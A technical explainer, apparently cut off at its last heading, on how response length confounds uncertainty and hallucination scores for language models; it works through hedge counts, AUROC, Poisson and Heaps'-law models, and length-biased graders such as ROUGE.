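# Response length as a confound in uncertainty and hallucination scores for language models

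## Uncertainty scores, hallucination scores and the length of a response

Large language models write fluent text whether or not the content is right. Researchers have developed many methods for estimating how likely it is that the model has made a mistake in a given response. Most of these methods produce an uncertainty score, a number that should be higher when the response is more likely to be wrong. A hallucination score is an uncertainty score that someone uses to flag false or unsupported content, by flagging responses that score above a threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) describes this step for confidence scores, which should be higher when a response is more likely to be right, so a response is flagged when its score falls below the threshold.

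*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" for content that is factually incorrect and also for content that the supplied context does not support. Many studies use a narrower test and check only whether the final answer was wrong. For example, *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses benchmark questions that each have one accepted answer, so a response that reaches that answer through an invented fact counts as correct.

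The length of a response complicates uncertainty and hallucination scores. For example, a model might be asked how many minutes a journey takes if the train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. One answer uses 40 words: "From 14:40 to 16:40 is two hours. From 16:40 to 17:05 is another 25 minutes. Two hours is 120 minutes, and 120 plus 25 makes 145. The journey therefore takes 145 minutes, which is two hours and 25 minutes altogether." A second answer takes 400 words to reach the same result. It also explains that timetables typically use the 24-hour clock, that some readers may prefer to convert both times to minutes after midnight (880 and 1,025), that one could count back from the arrival, and that the real train might sometimes run roughly five minutes late.

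Hedges, the words that express doubt, also become more frequent as a response gets longer. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to infer explanations from evidence, counts hedges with a list that includes "may", "could", "might", "roughly", "typically" and "sometimes". A counter built on that list finds none in the short answer and six in the long one, although none of the six casts doubt on the figure of 145 minutes. A rule that flags three or more hedges would therefore flag only the long answer, because longer text has room for more words of every kind. The list that Zollicoffer and colleagues use includes "maybe" and "perhaps", but also "however" and "although", which contrast one clause with another and are common in careful explanations.

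### Three families of score

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, so it falls as the response gets longer. Other scores based on token probabilities use the probability of the least probable token, or the average entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the candidates. These scores take almost no compute because they need only arithmetic on a single response.

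*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) divides methods into black-box ones, which use only the response text, and white-box ones, which also use token probabilities, internal activations or the model's parameters. According to *UQLM* (2025), which describes a Python package for computing such scores, the package's white-box scorers work only with services that expose token probabilities. Services often don't expose them. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces the error message to expect from the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of the token probabilities). In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer obtains them, but only with reasoning switched off, so the probabilities tend to be missing where the text is longest.

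**Agreement among sampled responses.** Ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the generation, and see whether the answers match. Semantic entropy is the best-known version. It groups the responses by meaning, usually with a second model that judges whether two texts imply each other, and then computes the entropy of the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_{C} P(C)\,\log P(C)$$

where $P(C)$ is the share of responses in group $C$. Ten responses that all give 145 minutes have an entropy of 0. If eight give 145 and two give 135, the entropy is $-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.50$. This needs no access beyond the text, but it multiplies the bill by about ten. It also has a blind spot, since a model that makes the same mistake ten times looks certain. And length can come back in: as Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language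 Models*, point out, several scores of this type use sequence probabilities inside their own calculation.

**Features of the written trace.** Many current models write a reasoning trace before the final answer, and anyone who can read the trace can compute features from it, such as the number of hedges, the number of self-directed questions, the words per step and the repetition of names. TRACT, Zollicoffer and colleagues' scorer, combines eleven features from ten sampled traces. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) uses one trace per question. It compares hedges with phrases such as "let me check" and adds the confidence that the model outputs when prompted.

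Trace features are black-box, but they need the trace, and commercial services often return only a shortened summary of it, which can affect a count of hedges. Pandey and colleagues found no hedges in 17.7% of full traces and 35.4% of summaries, and they attributed the difference to compression. The two figures come from different models, so compression may not explain all of the difference. Almost all the traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models with summarised traces, contained a hedge. Still, if a score changes when the provider edits the trace, it reflects the editing as well as the model.

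Some methods fall outside these three families. Some train a classifier on the model's internal activations, and others ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) groups methods that read hedges with those that ask for percentages, because both treat the model's own words as a report of its confidence. The effect of length gives reason to question whether a hedge is such a report.

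### AUROC and selective answering

To find out whether a score works, researchers need responses with labels. A grader (a rule, a metric or another model) marks each one correct or incorrect, and the usual summary is then the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name hides a simple definition, which Santilli and colleagues state as a probability:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_i < u_j \mid i \text{ correct},\ j \text{ incorrect})$$

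The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect response has a higher uncertainty score $u$ than a randomly chosen correct one. By convention, a tie counts as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that are always higher for incorrect responses give 1.

Here are six responses. A and C are the two train answers, and the rest answer other questions.

| Response | Label | Words | Hedges |
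|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 40 | 0 |
| B | correct | 150 | 2 |
| C | correct | 400 | 6 |
| D | incorrect | 180 | 3 |
| E | incorrect | 350 | 5 |
| F | incorrect | 600 | 9 |

Three correct and three incorrect responses make nine pairs. With the hedge count as the score, D and E each rank above A and B but below C, and F ranks above all three. The score therefore orders 7 of the 9 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.78, which would look like a respectable result in a paper.

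Scoring the six responses by word count instead of hedges leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC is again 0.78. This is the length-only baseline. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) recommends reporting it beside any new score, because a score that doesn't beat it hasn't been shown to measure anything other than length.

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks answers. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, prefer it because nobody has to decide whether "very likely" means 0.90 or 0.95. They contrast it with calibration error, which compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. A model that claims 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.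 Reversing a score's sign reverses the ranking, so an AUROC of 0.72 becomes 0.28, as Althoubi notes.

In practice, people mostly want a score for selective answering, where the system gives the answers it scores as safe and withholds the most uncertain ones, perhaps passing them to a person. The share it answers is its coverage. In the table, answering everything gives three errors in six, or 50%. Withholding F, which has the most hedges, lowers the error rate to two in five, or 40%. Withholding C next, the long and correct train answer, raises it back to two in four. Withholding E as well lowers it to one in three, and withholding D too brings it to zero. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average error rate over every level of coverage, so lower is better. Here it is about 0.29. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reports AURC alongside AUROC.

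Pandey and colleagues' selective answering system accepts traces without hedges immediately and applies a combined score to the rest. Across seven models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, it answered 71% of the questions with 89.7% accuracy, 9.2 percentage points higher than when answering all of them.

### Total length, number of steps and words per step

Response length can be measured in several ways, and researchers do not all correct for the same one. Total length is the number of tokens or words. The number of steps is how many separate pieces of reasoning the trace contains. Words per step is the total word count divided by the number of steps, and it often serves as the measure of verbosity, which means using more words than the content needs. A 400-word trace may have forty steps of ten words or ten steps of forty, and the trace with ten steps counts as more verbose by this measure.

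Counting steps depends on layout. Zollicoffer and colleagues split a trace at blank lines, fall back on list markers and then on single line breaks, and discard fragments shorter than five characters. Put the 400-word train answer into eight paragraphs and it has 50 words per step; break the same sentences into twenty paragraphs and it has 20. No word of the reasoning has changed. (Words per step is also a rough guide to verbosity at best, because a hard step may need its forty words.)

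Different measures of length can affect the same score in opposite directions. In TRACT, a high average number of words per step raises the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, as does a single sampled trace with unusually many steps. A very long single step lowers it, on the theory that such a step marks concentrated work. TRACT also uses words per step to adjust how heavily it relies on some of its other features. Braun and colleagues compare responses with similar token totals, and Althoubi subtracts what total output length predicts. Correcting for total length can therefore leave the effect of words per step in place, and vice versa.

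### Confounder, proxy and mediator

Why would a long response be a wrong one? There are at least three routes, and they call for different treatment.

- **Difficulty.** Hard question → long trace → many hedges. Also: hard question → wrong answer.
- **Doubt.** The model spreads its probability over several answers → it writes out and checks alternatives → long trace → many hedges. Also: the same spread → wrong answer.
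- **Habit.** Training or prompt style → long trace → many hedges. No arrow leads to a wrong answer.

A confounder is a third quantity that affects both the score and the correctness label, and so creates or distorts an association between them. On the difficulty route, the confounder is the difficulty of the question, and length is a proxy for it, meaning an easily measured stand-in for something harder to measure. On the doubt route, length is a mediator, meaning that doubt affects length, which in turn affects the hedge count. On the habit route, length is noise. Length can also be a confounder itself if the grader tends to mark long answers wrong, because it then affects both the score and the label directly.

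Correcting a score for length works as intended when length varies because of a model's habits. When length varies because of the model's uncertainty, the correction removes some of the signal the score was meant to measure. When length varies because of the question's difficulty, whether to correct for it depends on the score's purpose. Any sign that a question was hard is useful for deciding which answers to withhold, but identifying hard questions should not count as detecting faulty reasoning.

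Real traces mix all three routes, and a correlation cannot separate them. Devic and colleagues report that trace length rises closely with the count of words such as "maybe" and "wait". This could be because doubt makes traces longer, or simply because longer traces contain more words. They also tested the difficulty route on about 10,000 mathematics problems. Among problems of similar difficulty, length still distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than chance, so it was more than a proxy for difficulty, at least as rated by another language model.

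Response length distorts a score only if it correlates with error and the score also responds to length itself. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the hallucination rate on one dataset rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 in the longest, yet the uncertainty scores showed no consistent dependence on length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) offers a way to check whether a score responds to length. Its confidence score had a correlation of −0.16 with answer length for a Llama model on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Holding correctness fixed brought the correlation to −0.02, so it came mostly from wrong answers being longer and receiving lower confidence. On TriviaQA, the same check changed the correlation only from −0.23 to −0.18, so the score there does respond to length among answers with the same correctness label.

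A score that does respond to length can do harm in two ways. Where wrong answers run longer, as *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found for hallucinated responses, the score looks better than it is. Althoubi gives a stark case: for the model Qwen3-8B on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, hedge counts reached an AUROC of 0.807, and once he had removed the part that output length predicts, 0.474, slightly worse than chance. (If doubt was what made those traces long, the subtraction removed some real signal as well. Even so, counting the words would have been the cheaper detector.)

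When wrong answers aren't longer than right ones, the system may withhold correct but wordy answers and let short wrong ones through. This problem may not show up in the AUROC. Suppose an operator sets the system to withhold responses with three or more hedges, then adds a request for detailed explanations to the prompt, and every response in the table gains four hedges. The six responses stay in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.78, but the system now withholds all of them, including the 40-word answer about the train.

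## Why longer text contains more hedges, contrasts and entities

A simple probability model gives the number of hedges to expect in a text of a given length. Suppose each word has the same small chance $r$ of being a hedge, regardless of the words around it. A text of $L$ words then contains $rL$ hedges on average. It contains none if all $L$ words are something else, which has probability $(1-r)^L$, and for small $r$ this is very close to $e^{-rL}$. Therefore

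$$P(\text{at least one hedge}) = 1 - e^{-rL}$$

The probability of exactly $k$ hedges follows the Poisson distribution, the standard one for rare, independent events:

$$P(k\ \text{hedges}) = e^{-rL}\,\frac{(rL)^k}{k!}$$

Suppose a model hedges once per 100 words in everything it writes, and its correct traces run to 200 words and its incorrect ones to 400. (*The Illusion of Progress* also found that incorrect responses were longer.) Correct traces then contain two hedges on average and incorrect ones four. If we draw one of each at random, the incorrect trace has more hedges 73% of the time, the same number 12% of the time and fewer 15% of the time. Counting ties as half, hedge count detects incorrect traces with an AUROC of 0.79.

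In this example, every word has the same chance of being a hedge, so the model hedges at the same rate whether it is right or wrong. The hedge count is therefore only a noisy measure of length. The word count itself would separate right from wrong answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If all the traces were 400 words long, the two groups would have the same distribution of hedges, and the hedge count's AUROC would be 0.5.

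The size of the effect depends on the absolute lengths of the texts as well as their ratio. In this table, the incorrect text is always twice as long as the correct text, and the hedge rate is always one per 100 words.

| Words (correct / incorrect) | Mean hedges | AUROC of the hedge count | AUROC of "any hedge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 40 | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 70 / 140 | 0.7 / 1.4 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
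| 200 / 400 | 2 / 4 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 2,000 / 4,000 | 20 / 40 | over 0.99 | 0.50 |

The hedge count separates the two groups almost perfectly when traces are long, because the gap between their averages grows in proportion to length, while the random variation grows only with its square root. Checking only whether a trace contains a hedge works best at around 70 words against 140, then becomes less effective because nearly every long text contains one. A rule that accepts only hedge-free traces, like the first step of Pandey and colleagues' system, would accept 14% of the 200-word traces and 2% of the 400-word ones.

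Researchers use raw counts as measures of doubt. *CEDAR-GRPO* describes its measure of uncertainty markers as a density, but the figure it reports is the mean number per trace. This rose from 0.87 to 1.37 after training, which the paper interprets as the model learning to qualify its steps rather than write filler. The count would have risen just as much if the traces had become 57% longer and the rate of hedging had stayed the same. Length probably doesn't explain all the changes, though. It should have raised every count by about the same factor, but the paper's four other counts, such as self-corrections, rose by between 22% and 63%.

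### Contrast markers, distinct entities, maxima and overlap

A contrast marker links two clauses, so the expected number of markers depends on the number of clauses. A text of $c$ clauses has $c-1$ boundaries between clauses. If one in ten boundaries has a "but" or a "however", a 200-word text in ten-word clauses has 19 boundaries and about 1.9 markers, and a 400-word text has 39 boundaries and about 3.9 markers. But a 200-word text in five-word clauses also has 39 boundaries and about 3.9 markers. Dividing the marker count by the word count would therefore only partly correct for the number of clauses.

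Mentions of people, places and dates grow roughly in step with length. Distinct entities grow more slowly, because a text keeps coming back to the ones it has already named. Linguists know the same pattern for distinct words as Heaps' law, which *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) writes as

$$V(N) \approx C\,N^{\eta}$$

where $N$ is the number of words so far, $V(N)$ is the number of distinct words among them, $C$ is a constant that may depend on the language and the text, and $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. Large collections of English text typically give an $\eta$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

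With $\eta = 0.5$ and $C = 10$, a 200-word text has about 141 distinct words and a 400-word text has 200. Doubling the length raises the count of distinct words by 41% and lowers the ratio of distinct words to total words from 0.71 to 0.50, so both measures depend on length. A feature that measures repetition as the share of words that have already occurred would rise from 29% to 50% even if the style stayed the same.

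The exponent for a model's response is probably higher than 0.5. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites an analysis of texts with lengths of about $10^5$ to $10^9$, in which the exponent never increased as the text grew. If that also holds for shorter texts, the exponent starts near 1, when almost every word is new, and then declines. Doubling a response of a few hundred words would then add between 41% and 100% to its distinct words.

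The exponent may also differ between models. *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora* (2023) tested GPT-Neo, an early family of open models, on imitating biomedical abstracts. The imitations followed the law but gained vocabulary faster than the originals, mostly through words that occurred only once. The larger GPT-Neo models came closer to human text. A correction that suits one model may therefore not suit another.

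Some scores use an extreme value from a trace, such as the length of its longest step or the probability of its least probable token. A trace with more steps is more likely to contain an unusually long one. If each step independently has a 5% chance of exceeding 60 words, the longest step exceeds 60 words in 40% of ten-step traces and 64% of twenty-step traces.

The AUROC here has an exact value. Put the steps of a twenty-step incorrect trace and a ten-step correct trace into one pool. If all the step lengths come from the same distribution, each of the 30 steps is equally likely to be the longest, and 20 of them belong to the incorrect trace. The incorrect trace therefore has the longer maximum with probability 20/30, an AUROC of 0.67, whatever the shape of the distribution. The same calculation applies to the least probable token, as far as token probabilities are independent of each other.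 (TRACT treats a very long step as a sign of a correct answer, so there the effect would run the other way.)

Word overlap between two passages depends on their lengths. One common measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words the passages share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Suppose two answers agree completely, but one has 30 distinct words and the other has the same 30 plus 30 more. Their index is 0.5, so a score based on agreement between samples would treat the extra words as disagreement.

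Chance overlap also grows with length. Two passages that each contain 30 distinct words chosen at random from a topic vocabulary of 300 share three words on average, for an index of about 0.05. If each contains 60, they share twelve on average, and the index is about 0.11.

### Noisy rates and clustered hedges

Dividing the number of hedges by the text's length $L$ gives a rate whose average is $r$ at any length, but the variance of the measured rate is $r/L$, so rates from shorter texts are less reliable. If the average is one hedge per 100 words, the standard deviation of the measured rate is 0.5 hedges per 100 words for a 400-word text, 0.71 for a 200-word text and 1.41 for a 50-word text. A 50-word text cannot have a measured rate of one per 100 words, because no hedges gives a rate of zero and one hedge gives a rate of two.

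This matters when someone sets a threshold. Suppose all texts have the same underlying rate of one hedge per 100 words, and a system flags every response with at least two per 100 words. It will flag 39% of 50-word texts, 14% of 200-word texts and 5% of 400-word texts. Ranking by raw count pushes long texts to the top, while ranking by rate pushes short texts to both the top and the bottom, since 61% of the 50-word texts contain no hedge. This effect may not show up in the AUROC. In the example with 200 and 400 words, the rate has an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance.

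Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, use such a rate to score single-paragraph explanations of moral verdicts. Their score is the number of confidence markers minus the number of uncertainty markers, per 100 words. In an 80-word paragraph, one "perhaps" lowers the score by 1.25. They compare groups of explanations, and averaging over a large group cancels most of the noise. A hallucination score has to be computed for each response separately, so averaging can't reduce its noise in this way.

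Real hedges also tend to cluster. A difficult passage may contain several, as in "it may be that this could possibly", while a page of arithmetic contains none. If hedges always came in pairs, with one pair per 200 words on average, 200-word and 400-word traces would still average two and four hedges. But the share of 200-word traces with no hedges would rise from 14% to 37%, the AUROC of the count would fall from 0.79 to 0.71, and the variance of the rate would double. The simple model therefore overstates how closely a hedge count follows length and understates how noisy a rate is.

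Some hedges appear regardless of length. Suppose every response ends with the same one-hedge disclaimer and otherwise averages one hedge per 100 words. A 200-word text then averages 1.5 hedges per 100 words and a 400-word text averages 1.25, so dividing by length makes the shorter text look more uncertain. The Poisson model is still useful as a baseline, since it gives the AUROC to expect when length alone causes the difference in hedge counts.

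### When longer text really does contain more errors

So far, the extra words have carried no extra risk. But errors can accumulate in the same way as hedges, and then the growth is real. If each entity in a response has a probability $p$ of being false, independently of the others, a response with $n$ entities contains at least one false entity with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each entity independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a response with 10 entities has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and a response with 50 has a 64% chance, even though both are equally accurate per entity.

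Whether length should count against a response depends on what the label means. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), on systems that retrieve legal documents before answering, reports two hallucination rates. The claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. Both rates include unsupported claims, so true details that go beyond the reference material could count against a longer answer. A stricter version of each rate counts only claims that the reference contradicts.

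Suppose half the responses in a benchmark name 10 entities, half name 50, and every entity has the same 2% chance of being false. If "incorrect" means "contains any error", the number of entities predicts incorrect responses with an AUROC of 0.73. This is useful to an operator who wants to withhold any response that contains an error, but it doesn't help find the error, because every entity is equally likely to be false. If the grader labels each entity separately, the AUROC drops to 0.5.

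When a label covers only the final answer, a response may mention fifty entities before giving a single number, and a false one matters only if the number depends on it. In a calculation where every step has to be right and the model never corrects an error, the formula applies with steps in place of entities. If the model does check its work, a trace may be long because the model found and corrected an error.

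*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle financial requests, shows the gap between per-response and per-claim rates. It sorts responses from the model Kimi K3 into four groups by number of claims. The share of responses with at least one unconfirmed claim (hallucinated or unverified) rises from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most, while the share of individual claims that were unconfirmed stays between 3.6% and 4.6%. If each claim independently had a 4% chance of being unconfirmed, a response would need about 14 claims to have a 43% chance of containing an unconfirmed one, and about 41 claims to have an 81% chance.

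However, the errors were not independent. Across the 18 configurations that *AgenticFinBench* compares, the worst-affected 10% of questions contained between 38% and 93% of the unconfirmed claims. When errors are concentrated in a few responses, more responses have none, so for a given average error rate the formula tends to overstate how many responses contain an error.

How much one model appears to improve on another can depend on whether errors are counted per response or per claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines the response-level hallucination rate as whether the model makes any error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's responses contained a factual error only 3% less often than GPT-5.4's, although its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response.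 The previous release had a smaller gap. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its whole responses were 18% less likely to contain any errors. All of these comparisons use conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, so they describe unusually error-prone cases.

Error rates per claim and per response can rank models differently. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of the claims by the reasoning model o3 were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, but 22.0% of o3's responses contained a major incorrect claim, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o. The o3 responses also contained more correct claims, with an average of 7.7 compared with 6.8. Length may not fully explain the reversal, because the differences are small and the response-level rate counts only major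 errors.

### Error rates for named entities and other words

Counting entities would be a better hallucination score if entities were especially likely to be false. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a dataset that can be used to check whether they are. It contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, taken from an existing dataset where they were already split into short factual statements, each labelled true or false. Yeh and colleagues used GPT-4o to map those labels back to the original wording, then corrected the results by hand. If a sentence gives the right birth date but the wrong birthplace, only the birthplace is labelled "hallucinated".

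The dataset uses "entity" for any meaningful unit of text, including phrases such as "strategic thinking". A biography contains 120 entities on average, and 15% of all entities are hallucinated. If those errors were independent, only about three biographies in a billion would have none. Labelling texts like these as "contains any error" is useless because almost all of them would get the label.

For named entities in the usual sense, Yeh and colleagues report hallucination rates by word. The rate was 18.2% for words outside named entities and nearly double that for named entities, often above 30%. People's names were the exception at 13.4%, probably because the prompt had supplied the person's name. Ordinary nouns were hallucinated slightly more often than proper nouns (33.6% against 30.9%), and the rate for numbers was 36.2%. Prepositions and similar words had a rate of 11.7%.

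A count of named entities captures some real risk, because names are a common place for errors. But it misses false nouns and numbers, and most named entities are correct. Scores built on token probabilities have a similar problem. Yeh and colleagues tested five of them on HalluEntity. With Llama3-8B, the two simplest, token likelihood and entropy, reached an AUROC of only 0.57, while the best, Focus, reached 0.78. Focus concentrates on keywords such as names. It missed few of the false ones, but it also gave high uncertainty to many correct ones. Summing such a score over a whole response would penalise a long, accurate biography for containing many names.

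The test probably makes these scores look worse than they are, because other models computed the probabilities for text that ChatGPT had written. Those probabilities may not reflect ChatGPT's uncertainty.

### Factual precision and response length

The formula above assumes that the error rate per claim stays the same as a response gets longer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* by asking GPT-4o for texts of about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words on the same subjects. They measured factual precision, the share of individual facts in a response that outside sources support. For biographies of 183 people, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

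The four-point drop in precision means that the error rate per fact rose from 5.5% to 9.5%, a factor of about 1.7. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has five times as many facts as a 100-word one and about 8.6 times as many false ones. Most of that increase comes from having more facts, and the rest from lower precision.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the lower precision:

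- **Earlier errors cause later ones.** A false fact was slightly more likely to follow another false fact (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect disappeared after one fact. When the researchers inserted errors into the first sentence, the precision of everything after it was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% without the inserted errors.
- **A long preceding text makes accuracy harder.** They asked for a 200-word section on a person's career after an earlier section of varying length. The precision of the career section stayed between about 92.3% and 92.8%.
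- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** Writing 400 words on one part of a person's life gave lower precision than writing 200 words on each of two parts. The difference was between 2.25 and 2.86 percentage points.

The third explanation fits best. It also means that length is partly a proxy for how far a request goes beyond what the model knows, though a 500-word answer covering five familiar topics may be less likely to contain hallucinations than a 300-word answer about an obscure person's childhood.

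The weak correlation between neighbouring errors justifies treating errors as independent only within a response. The calculation subtracts each response's average error rate, so it does not show differences between responses, such as biographies of obscure people containing more errors throughout. The errors in *AgenticFinBench* are concentrated in this way, with some responses containing more errors than others.

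The size of the drop is uncertain because the precision results come from one model and an automatic grader. The grader checked each fact against Wikipedia and then, if necessary, against a single Google search. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 89% of 786 facts. If longer responses contain more obscure facts, the grader may fail to find support for some that are true, which would exaggerate the drop.

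*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) gives some evidence against the idea that a model runs out of reliable facts. In a dataset of responses with several claims each, hallucination rates did not rise systematically towards the end of a response, although earlier studies had often found that they did. But the dataset had too few long responses for significance tests, and a response of six or twelve claims may end before the model runs out. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, most of the decline in precision came between the first sentence (97.1%) and the second (92.0%). Precision across all sentences after the first was 90.8%.

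## Benchmarks in which the score and the grader both depend on length

An AUROC compares a score with labels from a grader that sometimes makes mistakes. If those mistakes are unrelated to the score, every method looks weaker, but the better methods still rank higher. But if the grader tends to reject long answers, the benchmark favors any score that rises with length, even one that doesn't detect errors.

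### Errors unrelated to the score

Let $A$ be the AUROC with perfect labels. Let $p$ be the share of truly correct responses among those graded correct, and $q$ the share of truly correct responses among those graded incorrect. The observed AUROC is the probability that a random response graded incorrect has a higher uncertainty score than a random response graded correct.

- With probability $p(1-q)$, both labels are right, and the score agrees with them with probability $A$.
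- With probability $(1-p)q$, both labels are wrong. The pair is the wrong way round, so the score agrees with the labels with probability $1-A$.
- Otherwise both responses are truly correct or both are truly incorrect, and the score agrees with the labels half the time.

All of this assumes that, among responses with the same true label, the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the score. Adding up the cases gives

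$$A_{\text{obs}} = p(1-q)A + (1-p)q(1-A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big]$$

which simplifies to

$$A_{\text{obs}} - 0.5 = (p-q)(A-0.5)$$

Suppose 90% of the responses graded correct really are correct ($p = 0.9$), and so are 20% of those graded incorrect ($q = 0.2$). Then a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.71, one with 0.70 appears to have 0.64, and a random score stays at 0.50. The methods stay in the same order as long as $p$ is greater than $q$. However, the gap between the two methods shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07 while the sampling noise stays about the same, so telling them apart takes roughly twice as many responses.

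*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves an equivalent formula for training classifiers on faulty labels. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) derives a special case in which correct and incorrect responses are equally common and the grader flips each label with the same probability $e$. The factor is then $1-2e$, so an $e$ of 10% turns a true AUROC of 0.80 into 0.74. The same flip rate lowers the AUROC more on a benchmark where the model gets most questions wrong. If only one response in ten is correct, $p$ is 0.50, $q$ is about 0.01, and the observed AUROC drops to 0.65.

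Santilli and colleagues reach the same result in other notation. By the formula, the observed AUROC in this situation is biased towards 0.5 unless the labels are perfect or the score is no better than chance, though the ranking of methods stays correct on average. They describe the AUROC as "biased toward 0.5" in their appendix but call it "noisy but unbiased" in the main text.

### Errors that follow length

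This example uses the six responses from the first section and a hypothetical grader that is accurate up to 300 words but rejects everything longer. Its only mistake is rejecting the 400-word train answer (C), which is correct. The last column is an invented second score that doesn't depend on length.

| Response | True label | Grader's label | Words | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | correct | 40 | 0.2 |
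| B | correct | correct | 150 | 0.5 |
| C | correct | incorrect | 400 | 0.1 |
| D | incorrect | incorrect | 180 | 0.4 |
| E | incorrect | incorrect | 350 | 0.8 |
| F | incorrect | incorrect | 600 | 0.9 |

With the true labels, the second score is better than the word count. With the grader's labels, the word count becomes perfect and the second score falls to not far above chance:

| Labels | AUROC of the word count | AUROC of the second score |
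|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| One correct answer rejected at random (average) | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Answers over 300 words rejected | 1.00 | 0.63 |

In the middle row, the grader also makes one mistake, but on A, B or C at random. $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 1/4, so the formula moves both AUROCs a quarter of the way to 0.5 and the second score stays ahead. The hedge count, which gives the same order as the word count, would also get a perfect AUROC from the biased grader.

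Santilli and colleagues call this a mutual bias. They conclude that the observed AUROC is too high if the grader tends to accept wrong answers with low uncertainty scores and reject right answers with high ones, and too low if the dependence runs the other way. The two effects could partly cancel if the dependence differed between truly correct and truly incorrect responses. Length is only one possible cause. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words might also raise a model's uncertainty while reducing an answer's overlap with the reference, which would make a word-matching grader more likely to reject it.

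### Why ROUGE rejects long answers

Many benchmarks for uncertainty scores use short factual questions and grade answers with ROUGE, a family of word-overlap metrics originally made for summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision divides its length by the number of words in the answer, recall divides it by the number in the reference, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. For an answer of $n$ words that contains the whole $m$-word reference,

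$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n+m}$$

The grader accepts an answer if its F1 reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. With a one-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, a correct answer passes only if it has at most five words. If the reference is "1813", then "It was published in 1813" passes with 0.33 and "It was first published in 1813" fails with 0.29. At a threshold of 0.5, the limit is three words. *The Illusion of Progress* gives a real example with the same reference, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", which scores 0.15. According to Ielanskyi and colleagues, most reference answers in the common datasets have one or two words.

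The limit is proportional to the reference's length, so a 100-word answer would need a reference of at least 18 words to pass at 0.3. This fits the finding in *The Illusion of Progress* that answers over 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right.

Some graders fail on short text instead. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used implementations of ROUGE-2 return zero when the answer or the reference has fewer than two words, and those of BLEU, another overlap metric, do so below four words. Both therefore count a correct one-word answer as wrong.

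### How the grader changes the ranking of methods

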